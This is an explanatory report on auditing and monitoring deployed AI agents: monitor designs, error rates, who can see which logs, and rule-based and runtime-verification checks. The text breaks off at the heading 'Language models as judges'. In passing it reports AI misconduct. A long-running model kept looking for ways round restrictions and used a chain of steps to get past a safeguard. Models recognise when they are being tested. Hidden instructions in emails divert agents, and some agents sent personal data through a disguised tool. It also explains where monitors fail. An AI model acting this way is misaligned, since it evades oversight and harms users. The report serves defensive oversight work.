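# Real-time auditing of deployed AI systems: what can be monitored, what it costs, and how results could decide permissions

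## What is real-time auditing, and why is testing before release not enough?

Real-time auditing means collecting and judging evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system while people are using it, quickly enough to influence what the system does next or what its operators allow it to do. It differs from the tests developers run before release and from inquiries after an accident. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's bad command may delete files before anyone reads the transcript.

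Audits have traditionally been slower than real-time auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper envisages outside experts with access to confidential information. A monitor, which can be a program, model or person, has the narrower job of examining a system's behaviour and returning a verdict or a score. At a 2025 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a participant asked "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) listed the question as open. One workable answer is that monitoring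 becomes auditing when someone compares the verdicts with a stated standard and keeps the evidence so that another person could check the conclusion. In real-time auditing, the conclusion also affects the system's permissions, meaning what it may do, such as read a file, spend money or change a live database.

### One request, from observation to permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the safety checks on the company's coding agent and includes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, that illustrates real-time auditing. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a body of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches a group of them, and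 proposes a command to delete every match. The agent has read a vague request too broadly, and neither it nor the user is hostile.

The loop begins when the monitor receives the proposed deletion as a tool call, which is a single request by an agent to run a command, open a page, change a file or use another service. In Anthropic's original design, the monitor is a second language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. They also remove what the tools return, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of the thing it is trying to delete or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor has since been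 given some further facts, including the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

The monitor then makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the command, it reasons about the same material in a slower second pass. Here the monitor should block, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer route, such as asking which branches the user meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to the user. Passing a decision to a stronger monitor or a person is called escalation. OpenAI runs a comparable check on its coding agent, Codex, and stops the run after repeated refusals.

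The request, the command, the verdict and the user's eventual answer then go into an audit log, which stores what a system saw and did and the decisions made about it. Each entry covers a single deletion, but several thousand entries, with a sample reviewed by people, might show that the agent often overreaches on shared servers, and the operator could withdraw its right to delete anything there. A long record without such problems might instead justify letting the agent tidy a test repository without asking.

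Anthropic's monitor performs a synchronous check, which finishes before the action runs and can therefore block it. Asynchronous review happens after the action and can only limit later harm. OpenAI's internal monitoring of coding agents is asynchronous. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that it reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, and that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before actions run. With asynchronous review, the remote branches would already be gone when the alert arrived, though someone could still restore them from a colleague's copy or revoke the agent's access before it reached the next repository. Irreversible actions need a synchronous check, which makes the agent wait and interrupts legitimate work when the monitor blocks an action by mistake.

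### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month, and careful reviewers establish that 50 of them were harmful. These counts are invented:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The ten harmful actions that the monitor missed are false negatives. The false-negative rate is therefore 10 out of 50, or 20%, and recall, the share of harmful actions that the monitor caught, is 80%. The 199 acceptable actions that it flagged are false positives, and the false-positive rate is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 40 out of 239, or about 17%. So about five in six flags are mistaken, even though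 the monitor flags only 2% of acceptable actions.

Precision looks poor here because harmful actions are rare. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If only 5 actions in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would catch 4 of them and flag about 200 acceptable ones, so its precision would drop to 2%. On a test set in which half the actions were harmful, its precision would be 98%. The precision a developer reports from a balanced test set will therefore not hold in live use.

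Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they usually trade off against each other. Anthropic's first pass catches more of the dangerous actions but raises many false alarms. The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. False negatives are the hardest of these quantities to count, because someone has to review the actions that the monitor passed. Filling in the table required reviewing all 9,761 of them, and almost nobody does this in live use.

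### Why tests before release fall short

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so an agent that asks before deleting remote branches in one run may delete them without asking in the next. Repeating a test many times shows roughly how often that happens, but only for the situation in the test. Rao and colleagues raise this problem and also note that controlled settings cannot reproduce the range of ways people use a system.

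OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, which the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sessions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a developer's account of its own fix, based on few cases, but it is fairly direct evidence that the first round of tests was incomplete.

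At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap between testing and real use with more realistic tests, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut off the old model's last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. They then counted misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast its rate in each of 20 categories. The typical forecast was good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. On average, the forecasts were no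 better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may reduce. Rare behaviour is a harder problem to solve. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 500 times a day.

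Even an accurate test result can become outdated through drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier evidence less relevant. Brundage and colleagues warn that drift can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and its successor. Changes to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison, but if it holds, developers who run checks only at each new release will miss much of the variation. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

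The system may also recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.2 classed traditional tests as evaluations almost every time, but did so for 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated conversations that replayed real ones. The traditional tests were mainly synthetic examples, which probably explains part of the difference. The result suggests that replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test.

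Reading a model's output for remarks about being tested will not reliably show whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of test awareness. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Neither the researchers nor the evaluator measured how much better models behave when they recognise a test, so it remains uncertain how much this distorts test results.

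Live auditing removes the artificial setting of a test, though a model that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise a monitor. Testing before release is still necessary because live use would reveal a rare and catastrophic failure only when it happened. Testing itself now needs live oversight too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends monitoring for unexpected activity and treats validating the monitors as a separate practice.

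### What there is to monitor, and what can run live

Rao and colleagues wrote their survey at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and finding the rest by following citations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The survey describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring, including its cost and the shortage of qualified staff. It does not measure how well any monitor works, and its literature search stopped in June 2025, before much of the evidence on agents appeared.

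The table below lists the survey's six categories and the question that defines each. The last column is this report's inference from the difficulties Rao and colleagues recorded; they did not sort the categories by speed.

| Category | Defining question | Can it run in real time? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Partly: failed commands show at once, wrong answers often later |
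| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Yes |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Mostly not |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Largely, for recognisable attacks |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Partly: only rules that a program or model can apply to an action |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No |

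The main obstacle to speed is obtaining ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge an output. It is often late, expensive or unavailable. A monitor can detect a failed command immediately, but it may take a year to learn whether a piece of financial advice was sound. Changes in how users behave also need long tracking, and some social harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single record contains them. Even in security, where live checks are most natural, NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the survey, lists detecting deceptive behaviour as underexplored.

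### One action, one session, one system, one developer

The evidence that blocks the branch deletion is used to decide whether that command may run now. It is little help in deciding whether the agent should keep working, because harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI reports that its long-running model used such a series to get around a safeguard that had stopped it. Catching this requires a monitor that follows the whole session, and the results bear on whether the agent may continue. OpenAI's monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it resume if the alarm was false.

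A deployed system consists of a model, its instructions, tools and settings, and its actual users. Judging such a system requires rates measured over many sessions, like those in the table of invented counts. These rates can justify widening access, narrowing it or returning to an earlier version. OpenAI made a decision about a whole deployed system when it suspended its long-running model for everyone who had it. Rates from one system are weak evidence about another, even when both use the same model. For example, giving an agent the password to a shared server lets it do damage that it otherwise could not.

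Judging a developer takes different evidence again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since harm can come from weak information security, poor safety decisions, or a model that never leaves the company. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after major releases and incidents, leaving only the fastest-changing behaviour to continuous automated monitoring. The results can determine whether a government buys from the company, whether an insurer covers it, and perhaps whether it may operate at all. Live monitoring helps with these decisions mainly by showing when an earlier finding no longer applies, for instance because the developer has replaced the model that the auditors examined.

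## What can be observed while an AI system is running, and by whom?

Each of these decisions depends on evidence about an agent, and several organisations usually hold parts of it. A business may run the agent on its own servers, use another company's model through a cloud host, and connect the agent to email, databases and payment services run by other firms.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To check this, an auditor needs the agent's own log, the log of the authorisation server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that carries all outgoing email. The agent writes only its own log, so the auditor can use the other two to find errors or omissions in it.

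### Eight signals and what each leaves out

A model's input and output text is the easiest signal to collect, and a monitor can read it almost at once. It can reveal a request for help with a crime, a leaked password or a misunderstood task, but not whether a factual answer is right or what the user did with it. The user and the business see this text directly, while the developer's and cloud host's access depends on their contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026) describes an interface that lets a company's security staff retrieve chats, uploaded files, logins and changes to settings. The interface would miss employees' use of AI through personal accounts, a gap that Rao and colleagues also note.

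Tool calls are more useful for preventing harm, because a monitor can examine each call before it runs. The monitor needs to see the call's arguments, which are details the agent supplies, such as a recipient, a file name or a database query. Without them, it couldn't distinguish emailing a contract to the firm's lawyer from emailing it to a newspaper, since both use the same tool. A call records only what the agent asked for. The action may fail, or the command may start a script whose contents the monitor never reads. The business running the agent can see every call. The developer may see the calls too, since the model writes them as part of its output, but not whether the business's software then changed or stopped them.

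Tool results are the data a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, a list of search hits or an error message. They arrive after the tool has run but usually before the agent's next action, and they show what information the agent was working from, including any hostile instructions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits both the query and the data returned, so an auditor could tell little beyond the fact that the call took place. The business sees the results, and the model's operator receives whatever the agent passes back to the model. The tool itself produces the result, which may be an incomplete record of what the tool did.

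Changes in the outside environment are better evidence of what happened than the agent's own log, because the agent does not write the record of them. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway logs a delivery one second after the agent logs the email. The gateway also calculates its own hash of the attachment, a short code that changes if the file does. Other changes can go unnoticed for much longer, such as the loss of a file that nobody opens for a month. Whoever runs the affected system sees the change first, and that may be a firm with no connection to the model's developer. The record may also not show that the agent made the change. Unless the gateway records which program sent a message, an auditor may be unable to tell the agent's emails from an employee's.

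Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it as it is produced, early enough to stop an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. But the experiments by Heidari and colleagues showed that written reasoning is an incomplete guide to a model's internal activity. The developer of a closed model can read the full reasoning when it runs the model itself, but may give customers only a summary.

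A model's internal activity consists of activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Only someone who runs the model and has built tools to record activations can observe them during generation. Activations need interpretation, for example by a probe, which is a small classifier trained on them, and they don't show what a tool did afterwards.

Identity and delegation records show which agent acted, for whom, and who gave it permission. Software can create these records at the moment of the call if each agent has its own credentials. The business and its authorisation server hold most of them. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent passes a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records only the second agent, so an auditor cannot see who started the work. Zhao points out that even a full record of approvals cannot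 show what the approver understood.

Totals across many users can expose misuse that looks harmless or isolated in any one conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Such patterns can take minutes to appear in a rapid attack, or weeks if behaviour changes slowly. A developer can look for them across its customers, but a business can look only across its own users. Totals also can't establish what users intended, which Rao and colleagues cite as a limitation of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage in aggregate.

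### Who can see what

The table covers the common case of a business that runs an agent using a closed model served by a cloud host. The entries are inferences based on where each record is created and on the published data terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Individual contracts differ.

| Signal | Model developer | Deploying business | User | Cloud host | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
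| Inputs and outputs | Depends on contract and host | Yes | Own sessions | Processes them; storage depends on contract | Only if shared |
| Tool calls and arguments | Depends on contract and host | Yes | If the product displays them | Those the model writes | Only if logged and shared |
| Tool results | Those returned to the model, if contract allows | Yes | If the product displays them | Those returned to the model | Only if logged and shared |
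| Outside changes | Rarely | In its own systems | In own files and accounts | In systems it hosts | Needs the affected firm's records |
| Written reasoning | Yes, where it has access to outputs | Full text, summary or none | Often a summary or none | Possibly, if it serves the model | By agreement |
| Activations | If it runs the model | No | No | Only with the developer's cooperation | By special agreement |
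| Identity and delegation | Customer account, rarely the person | Yes, within its own systems | Own approvals | Cloud credentials | Needs the authorisation server's log |
| Totals across users | Across customers, if contract allows | Across its own users | No | Across its customers, if contract allows | Only if shared |

The auditor cannot directly observe anything in the table, so the outcome of an audit can depend on what others choose to share. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The exercise took place before deployment, but an auditor of a live system who receives only a business's summary of its logs is at a similar disadvantage.

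People affected by an agent, such as the recipient of a misdirected email, may also have no access to evidence of what it did, even when they never chose to use it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing each role a different view of the evidence. Users would see the consequential steps and the current state of the task. Auditors would also see any overrides and the versions of the policy, the model and the software around it. An affected person would see only the action that involved them, the claimed basis for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

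### Contracts under which no data is kept

A model has to process a customer's text to answer, so a developer can check each request as it arrives, even if the developer stores nothing. Under a zero-data-retention contract, however, the developer can't compare requests later. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers, and approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under its zero-retention agreements. A stored result shows that a classifier flagged something, but without the text nobody at the company can re-examine the case or find harm that the classifier missed.

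In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to this problem, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, on every cloud that offers them. By default, its staff cannot read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can, but only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. OpenAI kept zero retention and announced a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system automatically checks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of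 an alert, and the customer can investigate the underlying text. OpenAI still retains images for review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. According to its *Covered Models*, the company offers some customers temporary zero retention while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much misuse such a system catches compared with ordinary retention.

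Who holds the data also depends on the cloud host. When a business uses Anthropic's restricted models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Microsoft does its own abuse monitoring of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. This can include human review, though Microsoft offers a modified arrangement for highly sensitive data. A business that has a zero-retention agreement with a developer still has to check what its host keeps.

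### Downloadable models and local installations

With a downloadable model, anyone can copy the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machines. The operator can record everything in the table's first seven rows that arises on its own systems, including the activations. The developer receives none of this unless the operator sends it, so it cannot total up misuse across users. A participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". An outside auditor depends on the operator's logs, and an operator who intends harm has a strong reason not to keep any.

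"Local" can also describe an agent program that runs on the user's computer but sends its text to a model in the cloud. The developer may then see the conversation and the file contents that the program sends, but not other changes on the machine. The user can inspect the program's messages because they pass through a computer the user controls.

### AudAgent: auditing from the user's side

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that uses that position to check whether an agent's handling of personal data matches a privacy policy. The tool, AudAgent, first has several language models read the policy independently. Each model lists the types of data in the policy and, for each type, how the company collects it, for what purpose, with whom the company may share it, and how long the company keeps it. In the experiments, AudAgent used four models and kept only the data types that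 at least three of them had found.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence such a vote gives. If each of *M* models judges an entry correctly with probability *α*, the models err independently, and inclusion and exclusion are equally likely beforehand, then when *m* of them vote to include an entry the probability that it belongs is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*))

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them agree against the fourth, the majority has about a 94% chance of being right. This assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but models trained on similar text may misread a vague clause in the same way. Zheng and colleagues also estimated each model's accuracy by comparing it with the vote, which cannot detect a mistake that most of the models share.

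AudAgent then turns the entries into small state machines, programs that step from one permitted condition to the next as data moves. It monitors the web traffic between the local agent program, the model and outside tools, and uses Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, to find items such as email addresses. It uses a hierarchy of terms to classify an email address as "contact information". If no entry permits the way an item is collected or sent, the tool flags it on a live diagram and can block the transfer.

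In one test of AudAgent, a user asked an agent to search for a friend, Bob, and save a fuller contact profile. The provider's policy allowed the agent to process Bob's details, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to send one to a search service.

A second test used US Social Security numbers, which none of the four providers' privacy policies explicitly protected. Agents built on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all refused to put a number into a web search. Zheng and colleagues then disguised the search tool as one that saved text to a file. The GPT-4o agent still refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. AudAgent blocked the attempts by all four agents when it had a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers. This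 was a small test of older models, so the refusals are weak evidence about current ones, but it shows why checking outgoing data can help when an agent has misunderstood a tool.

AudAgent's weak point is recognising personal data. On 100 prompts from one test set, its precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.75, so it missed a quarter of the items. On 100 samples from a harder set, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.52. It added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds per task for the three agents that could complete the timing test, after a start-up time of about 3.7 seconds.

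Because AudAgent runs on the user's machine, it is also limited in which promises it can check. It estimates retention from how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's traffic, which cannot show whether the provider has deleted its copy. It treats a purpose as legitimate if the item is relevant to the task, and would not detect a company later using the same data for something else. A user can check what data leaves the computer, but needs evidence from the provider to check what happens to it afterwards.

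### What a log entry needs

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, are drafting minimum requirements for agents' logs. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote the version that an IETF working group adopted in September 2026. The IETF draft requires seven kinds of information:

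- the agent's verified identity;
- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one;
- the tool or resource;
- the action requested and the decision on it;
- the time and an identifier that links related records;
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause.

Zhao notices that this list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. The draft also lets each organisation choose the form of its policy, though it says the policy should have versions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the task behind the action, the tool's inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, and the policy rule that matched. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) records the policy version and links each call to a session, a step in the agent's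 plan and the credential used.

The entry below combines these proposals to record one email from Zhao's example. The firm's policy, P-7, requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and attachment before the email is sent, through a grant from the authorisation server. The session number, model version, task wording and recipient's address are placeholders.

| Field | Entry | Who could confirm it |
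|---|---|---|
| Event and session | tx-19, session 204 | Agent's operator |
| Time of request | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Agent's operator |
| Agent and model | doc-agent/2.4.1, model version 7 | Operator and model provider |
| Acting for | user:alvarez | Authorisation server |
| Delegation chain | user:alvarez → doc-agent | Authorisation server |
| Task | Send the summary to outside counsel | User |
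| Tool and arguments | send_email; counsel@example.org; attachment hash 9f2c… | Mail gateway |
| Authorised by | user:alvarez at 10:02:11, grant g-5531 | Authorisation server |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3 | Firm's policy archive |
| Decision and reason | Allowed; recipient and attachment match the grant | Auditor, from the grant |
| Result | Delivered at 10:02:15; attachment hash matches | Mail gateway |
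| Later withdrawal of access | None | Authorisation server |

A different email, tx-23, shows why the authorisation field needs a source outside the agent. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant, and the authorisation server's complete log for the period contains no grant either. Someone may well have clicked "yes", but the email still broke P-7. For a third email, tx-31, the agent's log contains no grant and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so an auditor cannot decide whether the email complied. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, no number of other entries can settle whether the agent followed it.

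A log with more fields is also more sensitive, because a full entry may contain personal data and details of credentials. Operators have to protect the log from tampering and limit who can read it.

### Why no single party sees the whole system

Even good log entries are hard to combine when different machines and companies hold them. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring whether a system maintains consistent service. Workshop participants described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, and according to the literature, communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of every agent at the same instant. Two logs may therefore show the same actions in different orders, which matters when checking whether an email was approved before it was sent.

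Companies also can't directly observe what happens in each other's systems. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business deploying it monitors this and reports back. That business may not know what an outside application does with its data. Rao and colleagues also found legal and commercial reasons for these gaps: logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and companies have little incentive to disclose unfavourable information.

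A shared identifier on every related record would help, and the Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent. That operator can put identifiers on its own agents' calls but cannot make an outside mail or payment service preserve them. Agents' outputs also end up in reports and support tickets without the execution records. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some of the missing information by hiding statistical signals in each agent's choice of words. With all agent identifiers removed, the method's attribution rate was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

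Missing entries are even harder to find, because a log contains no trace of an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proposes comparing the log with an independent record in both directions. Every email in the agent's log should match a delivery at the gateway, and vice versa. This works for email if all of it must pass through one gateway. But an agent with a command line and an open internet connection can send data out by many other routes, which a firm that monitors only its mail gateway will miss.

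## How does a monitor reach a verdict, and what does it miss?

Once a relevant event is logged, a monitor still has to classify it as acceptable or not. Most monitors of single actions or sessions use one of four methods, which are fixed rules, checks on the order of events, language models acting as judges, and classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Operators can also watch totals across many sessions for unusual changes. The four methods fail on different kinds of harm, so two monitors with the same average accuracy may differ greatly in what they miss.

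### Fixed rules over tools and arguments

A fixed rule compares a tool call with conditions written beforehand, such as allowing email only to addresses at the agent's own firm. The same call always gets the same verdict under the same rules, so an auditor can repeat the check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that by default they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. Under those defaults, an agent with an email tool can send email to anyone.

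Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every call's tool name and arguments and blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
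3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, finds that the new policy would allow calls that the old one blocked. The change therefore needs approval.
4. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

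Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages to divert an agent. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. These tests approved every proposed expansion automatically, so the results show how well a language model writes policies but give little evidence about the benefit of the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed review, but a user who approved them carelessly would lose much of that protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's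 guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that the system ignores harm in an agent's text output.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions instead of asking a language model to write the rules. It uses the scopes in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. A scope is a bundle of permissions, such as those for reading a calendar. MiniScope ranks scopes by how many tools they cover, finds the least permissive set that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to approve it, and blocks calls outside it. In the paper's tests, commercial language models asked to choose the permissions themselves found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%.

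The smallest set may not be unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues use a cost model to pick one set without discussing whether other sets would do equally well. A more practical weakness is that MiniScope cannot distinguish a good use of a scope from a bad one. If the user lets the agent send mail, the agent can still send the wrong attachment to the wrong person.

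### Runtime verification: rules with a memory

A rule about a single call cannot express "no external upload after reading a secret", because an upload may be fine before the agent reads the secret and forbidden afterwards. Runtime verification handles such rules by checking them against the sequence of events as it grows. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* defines three verdicts on an unfinished sequence. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

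Let *p* mean that the agent uploads something to an outside address after reading a secret in the same session. Let *close* mean that the session ends and the agent loses its access. The property is then

¬*p* U *close*

which reads "no *p* until *close*". An invented session might run as follows, with two alternative endings:

| Event | Has the agent read a secret? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a public help page | No | Inconclusive |
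| 2. Uploads a chart to an outside site | No | Inconclusive |
| 3. Reads a file of passwords | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4. Runs some tests | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 5a. The session closes | Yes | Satisfied |
| 5b. Or: uploads an error report to an outside site | Yes | Violated |

The monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read a secret and whether the verdict is already final. After event 4 the agent has done nothing wrong, but it could still upload something, so a log that recorded "passed" at that point would be misleading. To prevent the violation in 5b, the monitor has to test the proposed upload before it runs and block it if the verdict would become "violated".

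The property is also only a rough proxy for the harm. It forbids the error report in 5b even if the report contains no passwords. It also relies on something else to label files as secret and addresses as external, so an unlabelled password file would never trigger it. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies similar checks to the quality of an agent's work, such as whether the agent searched before answering and whether every entity in the answer appeared in a tool's result.

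*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested the approach on recorded agent runs. It used five general properties, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or transferring money. In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the monitor flagged violations of at least one property in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Each recording contained only one user message, so nobody could have approved anything the agent later proposed. The monitor therefore flagged every action of a risky type, which a list of keywords could have done equally well.

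Memory helped more when the recordings contained relevant history. In two of the banking runs, the agent read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. One payment went to a known supplier and the other to an attacker's account that appeared only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on transfers with one that flagged only payees missing from earlier account records. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, while the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%. The test included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from several models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

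In 52.4% of all successful AgentDojo attacks, a property raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% the alarm came only at that call. A synchronous check could act on the alarm in both groups, but an asynchronous review would be too late for the second group unless someone could undo the action.

### Language models as judges

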